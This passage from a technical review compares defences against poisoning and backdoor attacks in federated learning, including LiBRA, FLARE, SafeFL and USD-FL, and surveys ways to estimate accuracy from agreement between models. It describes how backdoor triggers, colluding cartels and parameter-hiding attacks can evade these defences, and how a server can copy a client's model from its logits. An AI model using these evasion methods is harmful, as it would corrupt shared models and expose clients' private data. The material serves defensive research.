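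Suppose attackers make the averaged generator produce cat features for "dog" and dog features for "cat", while the other eight classes stay correct. An honest client that classifies everything correctly would score 80% for accuracy. An attacker that swaps the same two classes would score 100%, and so get a quarter more weight than the honest client. The swap would not affect the distance score, because the server would still be comparing the clients on the same mixture of cat and dog features. But if the attackers made the features meaningless, both scores would become less reliable.

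A class that few clients have data for causes a similar problem without any attack. If only one of ten clients has pictures of dogs, only that client's generator has learned to produce dog features. Averaging its parameters with those of the other nine could produce "dog" features that even that client's own classifier does not recognise, in which case the client would get no credit for what it has learned.

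Wang and colleagues tested the effect of early poisoning by starting the attacks in the first round, before the generator had learned anything from honest clients alone. GAN-Filter performed badly. FedFG stayed accurate in every MNIST test except the one with skewed data and three of the ten clients reversing their updates. This suggests that the averaged generator can tolerate crude poisoning, but less reliably when honest clients also disagree. Delaying the attacks doesn't always help, since GAN-Filter had 20 rounds without attackers in the table above and still collapsed when fake clients attacked.

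Attackers have less time to influence SafeFL's artificial examples, which they cannot change once the server has made them. But the server uses the same examples for the rest of training, almost 1,500 rounds on CIFAR-10, so a mistake lasts longer. SafeFL therefore depends heavily on how well the first clustering step removes attackers from the saved models.

Dou and colleagues tested this indirectly by replacing K-means with mean shift in that step and leaving the later grouping of losses unchanged. The table gives SafeFL-CL's detection accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 30% of clients are malicious. DBA is a backdoor attack that splits the trigger among several clients, and the trim attack targets defences that use medians or trimmed averages.

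| Attack | K-means for the saved models | Mean shift for the saved models |
|---|---|---|
| Trim | 100% | 79% |
| Scaled-up backdoor | 100% | 83% |
| DBA | 100% | 72% |
| Trim and DBA | 96% | 75% |
| Scaled-up backdoor and DBA | 98% | 75% |
| Adaptive | 95% | 79% |

With the worse clustering, SafeFL-CL was barely useful against DBA, since a server that flagged nobody would be right about 70% of the clients. Dou and colleagues do not report how many attackers contributed to the saved models, and the second algorithm may also have removed honest clients. Either way, the examples were much less useful when they came from a different selection of clients.

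Neither paper tests what happens when the generator or the saved models have never learned a class. SafeFL may still detect many attacks in that case. Dou and colleagues used 100 artificial examples for every dataset, including Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, so the set could not contain a separate example of each class. SafeFL-CL still classified 94% to 100% of the clients correctly. The examples were good enough to detect attacks that changed the model broadly, but a client whose model misclassified only one of the missing classes might have had a normal loss.

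## LiBRA, FLARE and USD-FL: which model outputs to compare

SD-CSFL, SafeFL and FedFG test every client on the same artificial inputs. In *LIBRA* (Tijani, Jiang and Liu, 2026), each client instead makes its own inputs by searching for those its model responds to most strongly. The server then compares the clients' logits. It could also compare their probabilities, as RIFLE does, or the internal values from which each model calculates its logits. This choice affects which attacks the server can detect and how much it learns about each client.

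### A table of responses

In LiBRA, each client trains on its own data as usual. It then

1. draws ten patterns of random noise for each class, using a shared seed so that all clients start with the same patterns
2. adjusts the patterns over 1,000 steps to raise its own model's logit for the intended class as far as possible
3. runs the finished patterns through its model and averages the logits for each class.

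With two classes, the result might look like this.

| | Logit for "cat" | Logit for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat patterns | 14 | −3 |
| Dog patterns | −2 | 11 |

Tijani and colleagues call this table the client's fingerprint. It has C × C entries for C classes, so a ten-class task needs 100 numbers, or 400 bytes, regardless of the model's size. Making the table requires no real data or labels.

The search may also help with backdoors. If a white square sharply raises a model's logit for "dog", a search for high "dog" logits may produce a similar pattern, which random noise alone almost never would. This is only a possible explanation for the results below. Tijani and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established how well the patterns cover the behaviour an attacker changes.

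### Choosing clients with Krum

The server compares the tables using Krum, a selection rule from 2017 that originally compared clients' parameters. Krum needs an upper limit f on the number of malicious clients among the n clients in a round. Each client's score is the sum of the squared distances from its table to the n − f − 2 nearest tables, and the server selects the client with the lowest score.

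Suppose there are ten clients, two of them malicious, so that each score covers six neighbours. The eight honest clients' tables are all a distance of 1 apart. The two attackers send identical tables at a distance of 2 from every honest client's table.

- An honest client scores 6 × 1² = 6.
- An attacker scores 0² + 5 × 2² = 20, because only one of its six neighbours can be the other attacker.

If Krum counted distances to all the other clients instead of only the nearest neighbours, it would choose the client nearest the mean, because that client has the smallest total squared distance to the others. One attacker could then send an extreme table to shift the mean, and a second could place its own table exactly there.

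Multi-Krum selects several clients by repeatedly removing the winner and scoring the rest again. Bulyan also selects several clients, then takes a trimmed average. LiBRA has a version of all three rules, changed only to compare tables instead of parameters.

### When the attackers are far enough away

Tijani and colleagues prove a lemma about how far apart the two groups must be. Suppose that no two honest clients are more than Δ apart, and that every attacker is at least (1 + γ)Δ from every honest client. In a round with ten clients and two attackers, an honest client scores at most 6Δ², while an attacker scores at least 5(1 + γ)²Δ². Krum therefore selects an honest client if (1 + γ)² > 6/5, which means that the attackers must be about 10% further away than the honest clients are from one another. In general, the condition is

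(1 + γ)² > (n − f − 2) / (n − 2f − 1)

where n is the number of clients left when the server makes its last selection. If the server selects three clients out of ten, the last selection is from eight, and the required margin rises to 16%.

The lemma applies to any measure of distance, including distance between parameters. It does not show that real attackers' tables are far enough away.

It also offers little to honest clients with unusual data. Suppose one of the eight honest clients is the dog expert, and its table is 3 away from everyone else's. The largest distance between honest clients is now 3, and the attackers are only 2 away from most of them, so the lemma no longer applies. Krum would still reject the attackers in this example, but the expert would have the worst score, at 6 × 3² = 54.

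Selecting only a few clients also excludes most of the ordinary ones. If eight of ten clients are honest, a server that selects three leaves out at least five honest clients, and Krum, which selects only one, leaves out at least seven.

### Eleven usable tests

Tijani and colleagues trained one network on Fashion-MNIST and two on CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network and the larger ResNet-9. There were 100 clients, 25 of them malicious, and all had similar data. Two attacks planted a backdoor, one with a one-pixel trigger and the other with a nine-pixel trigger. The other two flipped labels, either between one pair of classes or between four. The three networks and four attacks gave 12 combinations. In one of them, the attack succeeded only 29% of the time without a defence, so the researchers left it out of the main comparison.

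The next table gives the results for the one-pixel backdoor on CIFAR-10 with the smaller network. With ten classes, chance alone would give an attack success rate of about 10%.

| Rule | Compares | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Nothing | 82.0% | 98.4% |
| Krum | Parameters | 71.4% | 10.6% |
| Krum | LiBRA tables | 76.9% | 9.9% |
| Multi-Krum | Parameters | 77.4% | 10.4% |
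| Multi-Krum | LiBRA tables | 81.1% | 10.3% |
| Bulyan | Parameters | 71.9% | 52.8% |
| Bulyan | LiBRA tables | 74.9% | 10.2% |

LiBRA kept the attack success rate below 18% in all 11 combinations with all three rules. Bulyan's failure in the table was the only case where an attack succeeded when the rule compared parameters but not when it compared tables. Switching from parameters to tables raised accuracy in every combination for Krum and Multi-Krum, by a median of about four points, though Tijani and colleagues don't explain why. Taking the median of each parameter failed against both backdoors, with attack success rates of at least 86%.

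Client sampling made these tests easier than they look. A quarter of the clients were malicious, but the researchers put exactly two attackers in each round, and the server knew this number. If the server had drawn ten of the 100 clients at random, about 48% of rounds would have had more than two attackers. About 21% would have had four or more, but Krum can handle at most three among ten clients, because it requires n > 2f + 2, where n is the number of clients and f the number of attackers.

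The three repeats of each test also used the same random seed, so the differences between them reflect variation from hardware and software, not how much the result depended on which clients took part.

### Logits compared with probabilities

Tijani and colleagues compared the measures on the same client updates, using only the nine-pixel backdoor. For each measure they calculated the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacker gets a worse score than a randomly chosen honest client. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The features in this table are the outputs of the layer just before the logits.

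| Test | Clients selected | Parameters | Logits | Features | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.702 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 1 | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.739 | 0.898 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.904 | 0.653 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 3 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.752 | 0.895 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.876 | 0.551 |

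Logits were at most 0.006 worse than the full set of parameters, which for ResNet-9 contains 4.9 million numbers. Probabilities were worse than logits in every test.

One difference between logits and softmax probabilities is that softmax removes any constant shift in the logits. Suppose that, for one picture, client A's model outputs logits of 2.2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". Client B's logits are 3 higher for both classes, and client C's are 0 for "cat" and 2.2 for "dog".

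| Client | Logits (cat, dog) | Probabilities (cat, dog) | Squared logit distance from A | KL divergence of A from this client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5.2, 3.0 | 0.90, 0.10 | 18.0 | 0 |
| C | 0.0, 2.2 | 0.10, 0.90 | 9.7 | 1.76 |

The KL divergence between A and B is zero, while the divergence between A and C is large. But C's logits are closer to A's than B's are, even though C gives the opposite answer to A.

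Wan, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning* that the KL divergence is never more than a quarter of the squared logit distance. Two clients with nearly equal logits therefore make nearly equal predictions, though equal predictions can come from very different logits.

Large constant shifts are probably rare among clients that start each round from the same model. They could be a bigger problem if clients use different architectures, which LiBRA allows in principle. The search may produce much higher logits in one kind of network than in another, so an honest client with an uncommon architecture could look like an outlier. Tijani and colleagues have not tested mixed architectures.

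A server could remove the shifts by subtracting the average of each row of the table from the logits in that row. A and B would then both have logits of 1.1 and −1.1, while C would have −1.1 and 1.1. The researchers did not include this version in their comparison, so it is unclear whether the shifts helped to detect attackers.

A more likely reason for the poor results with probabilities is that LiBRA's patterns are designed to produce extreme logits. If one client's cat patterns give logits of 20 and 0 and another's give 40 and 0, the logits differ by 20, but the probabilities of "cat" are both almost exactly 1 and differ by only about two in a billion. Tables of these probabilities therefore look much the same for every client. Probabilities might work better on ordinary pictures, where predictions are less certain. Tijani and colleagues also measured the straight-line distance between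 probabilities, so their result does not show how well KL divergence would have worked.

Probabilities were still good enough for choosing clients. In the ResNet-9 test with an AUC of 0.551, only 2.3% of the clients selected using probabilities would have been malicious, compared with 20% for a random choice. The AUC depends on the whole ranking, but Krum needs only a few honest clients at the top. Measured by the share of selected clients that were malicious, probabilities did at least as well as features in all six tests.

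### FLARE: comparing internal features

Comparing penultimate-layer outputs can show differences between models that comparing logits would miss. Suppose each model calculates its logit for "dog" by adding two features from its penultimate layer. For the same picture, one client's model produces features of 3 and 0, and another's produces 0 and 3. The logit is 3 in both cases.

*FLARE*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, uses these features to find malicious clients. They first published the method in 2022 and later extended it in a journal version. The server has about ten clean images, all from one class. It needs their labels to train the first global model, but not to compute the trust scores.

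In each round, the server runs every client's model on the images and records the features, 128 numbers per image in the main tests. It then compares each pair of clients using the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. This is approximately

MMD = (average similarity within client i's features) + (average similarity within client j's) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

The similarity of two sets of features is close to 1 if they are nearly equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the average similarity is 0.8 within each client and 0.5 between the two clients, the MMD is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the average similarity between the clients is also 0.8, the MMD is zero.

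Each client then "votes" for the half of the clients nearest to it, and the number of votes v_i determines the client's weight:

w_i = exp(v_i) / Σ_j exp(v_j)

Counting votes limits what colluding attackers can gain. Attackers with identical features have an MMD of about zero from one another, so averaging distances would improve their scores. With votes, each of three attackers among ten clients can get only two votes from fellow attackers.

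The exponential turns small differences in votes into large differences in weight. Suppose nine clients are similar and the tenth differs from them all. Each client casts five votes, and none go to the tenth. If the 50 votes are spread as evenly as possible over the other nine, the tenth client gets about 0.04% of the total weight, whether it is an attacker or the dog expert. Even among the nine, a client that receives six votes gets 2.7 times the weight of one that receives five.

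### Attacks that hide among the parameters

FLARE's tests used a stronger kind of backdoor attack than LiBRA's. One of the ten clients was malicious, and it trained its model to respond to the trigger while keeping its parameters close to the average honest update. In six tests on three image datasets, the attack success rate was 0% under FLARE and between 52% and 100% under Krum. In five of those tests, it was higher under Krum than under plain averaging. Krum is especially vulnerable to this attack because it selects a single client, and if that client is malicious, its model becomes the global model.

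Tijani and colleagues show that LiBRA's tables rank clients about as well as parameters do. But the attackers in their tests did not try to hide their parameters, and Krum already worked well against them. The tests did not include the kind of attack that defeats Krum. The tables might reveal such an attack, since they measure what a model does, but these results do not show that they would.

The comparison of features in LiBRA's tests is also weak evidence about FLARE. Tijani and colleagues averaged each client's features over the patterns but kept a separate row of logits for each class. FLARE uses real images and compares whole sets of features. In FLARE's tests, an attacker that tried to imitate honest features never both avoided detection and succeeded in the same round.

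FLARE became less effective when about 30% of clients were malicious, although in theory it should tolerate almost half. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the way the server samples clients. If 15 of 50 clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random each round, six or more of the ten will be malicious in 3% of rounds. Over 20 rounds, the chance of at least one such round is 46%.

Differences between honest clients' data also weaken FLARE. *Two Heads Are Better than One* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) retested it on Fashion-MNIST with 20% of clients malicious. The paper proposes a rival defence, GeminiGuard, but three of its authors also worked on FLARE. The table shows how often a backdoor attack with a fixed visible trigger succeeded against FLARE.

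| Clients' data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Similar | 1.9% |
| Different levels of noise | 6.2% |
| Mixes of classes drawn from a Dirichlet distribution | 7.0% |
| Two classes per client | 7.9% |
| Very different amounts of data | 22.0% |

The worst result came when clients had different amounts of data, a condition most tests of trust scores don't cover. One possible reason is that a client with few examples overfits, which could make its features unusual.

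GeminiGuard first removes clients whose parameters look suspicious and then compares features from several layers. In tests with rare natural inputs as the trigger, the attack success rate was at most 0.6% against GeminiGuard and 2.8% to 11.2% against FLARE. Lyu and colleagues also found that GeminiGuard did worse with only the penultimate layer than with two or three layers. This suggests that some backdoors are easier to detect in the model's inner layers, which a server that receives only logits cannot inspect.

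### USD-FL: a threshold that moves

USD-FL also compares logits, but it uses them quite differently. Wang, Sahay and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning Based Signal Classifiers*, designed it for devices that learn to recognise types of radio signal. The server has 500 labelled signals, covering eight of the ten types, and rejects any client whose accuracy on them is too low:

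minimum accuracy = accuracy of the previous global model − γ

The server sets γ from the average distance between clients' logits, so this distance affects how strict the test is, but the test still needs labels. In the experiments, γ could vary only between 30 and 40 percentage points. If the previous global model was 70% accurate, the minimum accuracy needed to pass was therefore between 30% and 40%. A backdoored model that was 69% accurate on ordinary signals would pass easily.

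The allowance grows with the average distance to avoid rejecting honest devices whose data differ. However, attackers who increase the disagreement also make the test more lenient for everyone, by up to ten points.

The distance is the 1-Wasserstein distance, which FedBary uses to compare clients' data. For each class, the server takes a client's logits for all 500 signals and finds the least total change that would turn them into another client's logits, ignoring their order. Suppose one client's logits for "dog" are 0 for a cat picture and 4 for a dog picture, and another client's are 4 and 0. Both sets contain the same values, so the distance is zero, even though the clients disagree about both pictures.

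The designers see ignoring the order as an advantage. In an example with two malicious and two honest devices, the 1-Wasserstein distance placed the malicious devices closer to each other than to the honest ones, while two ordinary distances did not. But four devices are too few to show that this holds in general.

After round 25 of the main experiments, three of the ten devices began to train on signals with small, deliberately misleading changes. USD-FL's final accuracy was within one percentage point of the accuracy reached without attackers when devices had similar data, and within four points when each device had only five of the ten signal types. Its false rejection rates were 0% and 0.3%, respectively. Two competing methods that also tested models on the labelled signals had rates of 11% to 13%, although the server gave them the number of attackers.

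These are good results against attacks that make a client's model much less accurate. The main experiments did not compare USD-FL with a fixed allowance of, say, 35 points, so they do not show whether measuring the distance between logits helped.

### What the server has to see

FLARE and USD-FL need each client's complete model because the server runs it on its own inputs, so neither method can work with secure aggregation.

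LiBRA's server can choose clients without looking at their parameters, but Tijani and colleagues still had every client upload its parameters for averaging. In principle, the server could use the tables to choose clients and then use secure aggregation to obtain only the sum of their updates. This would not help with Krum, which chooses only one client, so the sum would be that client's update. It would not work with Bulyan either, which needs the individual parameters for its trimmed average. With Multi-Krum, the server would learn only the sum of three updates, although two of the three clients could share theirs with the server, which could then subtract them to recover the third.

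Hiding the parameters would also let an attacker send a clean model's table with a backdoored update. DifFense has the same weakness when clients answer the server's queries themselves. A server with the parameters can catch this by repeating the calculation, since all clients start from the same random patterns. For ResNet-9, the calculation took about 19 seconds per client on the graphics card used in the tests, so checking ten clients would take about three minutes. But the server would then have to examine the parameters, which LiBRA was meant to make unnecessary.

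The search also added between 78% and 217% to clients' training time. With ResNet-9, comparing tables instead of parameters saved the server about 0.2 seconds per round, but each client spent 19 seconds making its table. Tijani and colleagues mention that 100 steps worked about as well as 1,000 in earlier tests with the two smaller networks, which would cut the search time to a tenth.

Even a correctly calculated table can miss an attack. ResNet-9 has 4,909,002 parameters and the table has 100 entries. A small change to the parameters has to satisfy at most 100 linear equations to leave every entry the same, so the parameters can still move in at least 4,908,902 independent directions. The entries stay the same only to first order, so a larger change might still show up. Tijani and colleagues point out that an attacker could look for a backdoor among these directions, but they have not tested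 this attack or one with forged tables.

### What logits reveal about a client

Sharing predictions instead of parameters protects clients less than it might seem. Wan and colleagues studied a server that follows the protocol but tries to copy a client's model. The server has the unlabelled public inputs and the client's logits for them, but not the client's data or model architecture.

The server averages the client's logits from the last four rounds, giving more weight to recent rounds, and trains its own model to reproduce the average. The next table compares these copies with the original client models. In the last three tests, the private data were photographs of house numbers.

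| Public inputs | Client's model | Server's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, similar to the private data | 83.4% | 83.8% |
| House numbers | 71.1% | 71.3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 53.6% | 53.8% |
| Photographs from Tiny-ImageNet | 51.1% | 53.5% |

Unrelated public images made the client's own model less accurate, but the attack still produced a copy just as good as that weaker model. The attack also worked when clients had skewed data and when the client's network was much larger than the server's.

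Wan and colleagues note that a copy of the model, even without the data, can be a first step towards other attacks, such as finding out whether the client trained on a particular record. If the client is a hospital, that could reveal that someone was a patient.

Adding noise to the logits lowered the accuracy of both the server's copy and the client's original model. Wan and colleagues propose adding noise only to the class where it would most disturb the server's training. In one test, this defence limited the copy's accuracy to about 61%, but it also lowered the original's from 71% to about 59%, so the copy was still at least as accurate as the model it imitated.

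These results apply most directly to systems like RIFLE, Cronus and FedDistill, whose clients send predictions for a whole public dataset. For CIFAR-10, each client sends at least 500,000 numbers per round. A LiBRA table contains only 100 numbers, so it probably reveals much less, but nobody has tested how much a server could learn from a client's tables over many rounds.

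## When agreement between models is evidence of accuracy

A server has to decide how much weight to give agreement among its clients' predictions, however it obtains those predictions. The table compares ten methods on the four choices behind every trust score and lists what must be true of most clients for each method to work.

| Method | Probe inputs | Reference | Distance | Decision | What must hold for most clients |
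|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIFLE | Public images | Server's own model | KL divergence | Less weight; flag if the KL change is zero or less | Their average moves the server towards the right answers |
| FedRAD | Unlabelled images | Median logit | How rarely a client supplies the median | Less weight | Their median logits favour the right class |
| Cronus | Public images | Average of the clients | Distance along the direction of greatest spread | Remove for that image | They are honest and predict alike |
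| ExpGuard | Public images | Average of the clients | The same, added up over images and rounds | Less weight | They are honest and predict alike |
| DeepSight | Random noise | Global model | Ratio of probabilities, plus output-layer changes | Reject suspicious groups | They train on a broad mix of labels |
| SD-CSFL | Generated pictures | Other clients' scores | Rank by entropy | Reject both ends | They fill the middle of the ranking |
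| SafeFL-CL | Examples learned from past global models | Labels learned with them | Loss | Keep the largest group | They are honest, in the early rounds too |
| FedFG | Features from clients' generators | Other clients and the intended labels | Hellinger distance, accuracy | Reject outliers | They are honest and send sound generators |
| LiBRA | Patterns each client optimises | Nearest clients | Squared distance between logits | Keep the best few | They are closer to one another than to attackers |
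| FLARE | About ten clean images | Other clients | Discrepancy between features | Weight by votes | They are honest and have similar features |

All of these methods except DeepSight rate a client as more trustworthy when its outputs resemble those of the other clients, or of a model built from their updates. This makes sense only if models that agree are usually right.

Statisticians worked on this problem long before federated learning. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often observers made mistakes in patients' records when nobody knew the true answers. The method alternates between estimating the answers from the observers' error rates and estimating those rates from the answers.

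### Working out accuracy from agreement rates

With two classes and independent errors, simple algebra is enough. Suppose one model is right about a share a of the pictures and another about a share b, and that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

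2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Each bracket is 0 for a model that guesses, 1 for a model that is always right and −1 for a model that is always wrong. Two models have only one agreement rate, which is not enough to determine both accuracies. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell) shows that the three agreement rates among three models are enough to solve for all three accuracies.

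Suppose models A and B agree on 74% of the pictures, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If x, y and z are the brackets for A, B and C, then

xy = 0.48, xz = 0.32, yz = 0.24

x² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64

So x is either 0.8 or −0.8. If x is 0.8, then y is 0.6 and z is 0.4, and the models' accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%. If x is −0.8, then y is −0.6 and z is −0.4, and the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30%.

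Both solutions fit the agreement rates exactly, so choosing between them requires an assumption, and more pictures would not help. Platanios and colleagues assume that every model beats chance. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, assume only that most do. The weaker assumption suits a federation better because it allows for a few clients that flip labels. A client with 20% accuracy would agree with model A on only 26% of the pictures, so its bracket would be negative, and the server could even reverse its answers and use them.

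Adding classes increases the number of solutions to rule out. Ten classes, for example, can be relabelled in 3,628,800 ways without changing how often the clients agree.

### When one class is harder than the other

The equation also gives the wrong accuracy if one class is harder to classify. Suppose two models each classify 95% of cats and 60% of dogs correctly, with independent errors within each class. If half the pictures show cats and half show dogs, each model's accuracy is 77.5%. The models agree on 71.25% of the pictures, from which the equation gives an accuracy of 82.6%. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) argues that the solution of Platanios and colleagues for independent classifiers is logically inconsistent, although their general equations are correct.

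Parisi and colleagues avoid the problem in this example by using the covariance between two models' answers, which removes the agreement that comes merely from giving the same answer often. If "cat" counts as +1 and "dog" as −1, and errors are independent within each class,

covariance of i and j = (2π_i − 1)(2π_j − 1)(1 − b²)

Here π is a model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on cats and its accuracy on dogs, and b is now the difference between the shares of cats and dogs. The last factor is the same for every pair, so the server can rank the models without knowing it. To find the accuracies themselves, the server has to estimate only that factor, according to *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014). The paper considers classifiers trained on private data, a situation close to that of a federated server.

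Parisi and colleagues then weight each model by its entry in the leading eigenvector of these covariances. The entry is proportional to 2π − 1. This weighting can protect accurate models that a majority vote would overrule. Suppose eight of ten clients were trained without any pictures of dogs and label every picture a cat, while the other two correctly label 90% of each class. A majority vote would label every picture a cat. But a client that always gives the same answer has zero covariance with every other client, so the two accurate clients would get all the weight.

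Two label flippers with 10% accuracy would have the same covariance as the two experts. The assumption that most clients beat chance does not hold here, because the other eight are no better than chance, so the server cannot determine whether the pair it has found is the experts or the flippers.

### Errors that models share

Independence is the assumption more likely to fail. Suppose every model gets the same fifth of the pictures wrong, and each makes independent mistakes on 12.5% of the rest. The models are right about 70% of the pictures, but any two agree on 82.5%, so the equation gives an accuracy of 90%. With ten such models, all 45 agreement rates would be the same and fit the equation perfectly, so checking whether the rates are consistent would not reveal the problem.

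Platanios and colleagues give a general equation that allows for shared errors:

agreement rate = 1 − e_i − e_j + 2e_ij

Here e_i and e_j are the two error rates, and e_ij is the share of inputs on which both models are wrong. The equation is always true for two classes, but each pair of models adds an unknown, e_ij. Ten models have 1,023 unknown error rates, one for each model and each group of models, and only 1,013 agreement rates to determine them. Many solutions therefore fit, and Platanios and colleagues choose the one in which errors are closest to independent.

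One test used NELL, a system that learns to sort noun phrases into categories such as rivers and cities. Its designers had tried to make its classifiers err independently by giving them different clues, such as spelling or nearby verbs, but two classifiers were still wrong together roughly nine times as often as independence would predict. Estimates that assumed independence were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some of the estimated error rates were impossible. The more flexible method, which did not assume independence, was off by 0.5 points.

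That result is impressive, but the classifiers were accurate and used different information. On a harder task, working out from brain scans which passage of a novel someone was reading, the average error was 4.4 points with eight classifiers and 11 points with four.

Large language models often make the same errors, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on two collections of benchmark results. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection and 60% in the other, about twice the baseline or more. More accurate models had more similar errors. In a small exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that all four models were wrong about six of 46 science questions, and that models from different companies shared some of their confident mistakes.

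When models share errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the correct answer.

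Federated clients usually have even more in common. In RIFLE, as Arefijamal and colleagues describe it, the server sends its current parameters to the selected clients at the start of each round. Suppose that model is wrong about 30% of the pictures in a two-class task, and local training changes each client's answer on only 4% of them. Two clients can then disagree on at most 8% of the pictures, while each is still wrong about at least 26%. If they are equally accurate and agree on 92%, mostly because they started from the same model, the independence equation gives an accuracy of 96%, although the true figure is at most 74%.

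Cronus clients keep their own models, but training on the same combined predictions pushes them towards the same errors on the inputs the server uses to compare them. Using different architectures might help a little. Chang and colleagues found that mixing architectures raised accuracy by 1.4 to 8 points on a dataset of shopping records, but they did not measure how many errors the models shared.

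### Clients that coordinate their errors

Malicious clients can share errors on purpose. Parisi and colleagues analyse a "cartel" whose members all aim for the same false set of labels. If those labels are unrelated to the truth and there are enough inputs, their method ignores the cartel completely as long as

Σ (2π_i − 1)² over honest clients > Σ (2ξ_j − 1)² over cartel members

where ξ_j is the balanced accuracy with which member j reproduces the cartel's labels.

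An honest majority does not guarantee this. If honest clients are 80% accurate, each adds 0.36 to the left side, while a cartel member that follows its instructions perfectly adds 1 to the right. Among 100 clients, the method would ignore a cartel of 26. With a cartel of 27, the leading eigenvector would put all its weight on the cartel. A simple majority vote would still label about 99% of the pictures correctly if the honest clients' errors were independent.

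In simulations by Parisi and colleagues, the spectral method did better than a majority vote, and it was still almost perfect when 20% of the classifiers formed a cartel. The honest classifiers had balanced accuracies between 30% and 80%. Many were therefore close to guessing, which gave a large advantage to a method that could pick out the good ones. The safer rule therefore depends on how accurate the honest clients are, and a server without labels does not have that information.

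### Disagreement between two training runs

Other researchers use disagreement to estimate error without assuming that the models' errors are independent. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained networks of the same design several times and compared their predictions on unlabelled test images. The share of images on which two networks disagreed was close to the share that each got wrong. This match was not guaranteed, because two networks that are each wrong about 10% of the images could disagree on anywhere from none to 20% of them.

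The next table gives their averages for CIFAR-10 with 10,000 training images.

| What differed between the two runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters and training data | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting parameters only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training data only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

With two classes, this pattern cannot occur if the models' errors are independent, unless the models are perfect or guessing. According to the general equation, two equally accurate models have a disagreement rate equal to their error rate only if they share half of their errors. Suppose two such models disagree on 10% of the pictures. The server would see the same predictions whether each model is wrong about 5.3% of the pictures, as independent errors would imply, or about 10%, as the pattern found by Jiang and colleagues would imply.

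Jiang and colleagues prove that disagreement equals error, on average over training runs, if the runs as a group are calibrated. Consider all the pictures that 80% of runs would call cats and 20% would call dogs. Calibration means that 80% of these pictures really do show cats. Two randomly chosen runs disagree on

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%

of the pictures. A randomly chosen run mistakes a fifth of the cats for dogs and four fifths of the dogs for cats, so its error rate is

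0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%

If only half of the pictures showed cats, the disagreement would still be 32%, but the error rate would be 50%.

They also prove that the gap between disagreement and error is at most a measure of the group's calibration error. This limit was quite loose in the tests above. For groups of 100 networks, it was 4 to 10 percentage points, while the actual gaps were 1 to 3.

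Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the argument is circular, because checking calibration on new data requires labels for those data, and anyone who has the labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, but suggest that calibration may be a safe assumption when the test data resemble the training data.

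Kirsch and Gal tested that suggestion with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration was worse on images where the networks disagreed more, even when the images came from CIFAR-10, and worse still on CINIC-10. They also showed that the average disagreement in the proof is just the error rate that the group's own probabilities predict. The same theorem would apply to a single model that assigned a probability of 80% to "cat" and 20% to "dog". Low disagreement therefore means that the group is confident, and the proof assumes that this confidence is justified when it assumes calibration.

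In practice, disagreement often predicts error better than the theory suggests. Kirsch and Gal found that error still rose almost linearly with disagreement. Jiang and colleagues trained pre-trained networks on one style of image (photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on all four. Disagreement and error rates roughly matched in all but three combinations of training and test style. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found poor calibration on two datasets unlike the training data, but agreement still ranked models in nearly the same order as accuracy did, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98.

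Many trust scores need only a good ranking. But these experiments compare models that nobody had manipulated. Disagreement is also a single number shared by both models, so if an honest client and an attacker disagree on 40% of the pictures, the server cannot tell from that figure alone which of them is wrong.

### Bounds instead of estimates

If one model's error rate is known, its rate of disagreement with a second model limits how accurate or inaccurate the second can be. For example, if the server's model is wrong about 10% of the pictures and a client's model disagrees with it on 5%, the client's model must be wrong about between 5% and 15%. This follows without assuming that the models' errors are independent or that their confidence is calibrated. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) develops the idea for models too complex to have a useful error guarantee of their own. It finds a simpler model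 that has one and adds to that guarantee a term for the disagreement between the two models, measured on unlabelled data.

A federated server will struggle to find a reference model with a known error, because measuring that error normally takes labels. The unlabelled inputs also have to come from the distribution on which the error matters.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, start with labelled data from one source and unlabelled data from the target where the model will be used. They train a second classifier, called the critic, to agree with the model on the source data and disagree with it as much as possible on the target data. With probability at least 1 − δ, and under an assumption about the critic, the bound is

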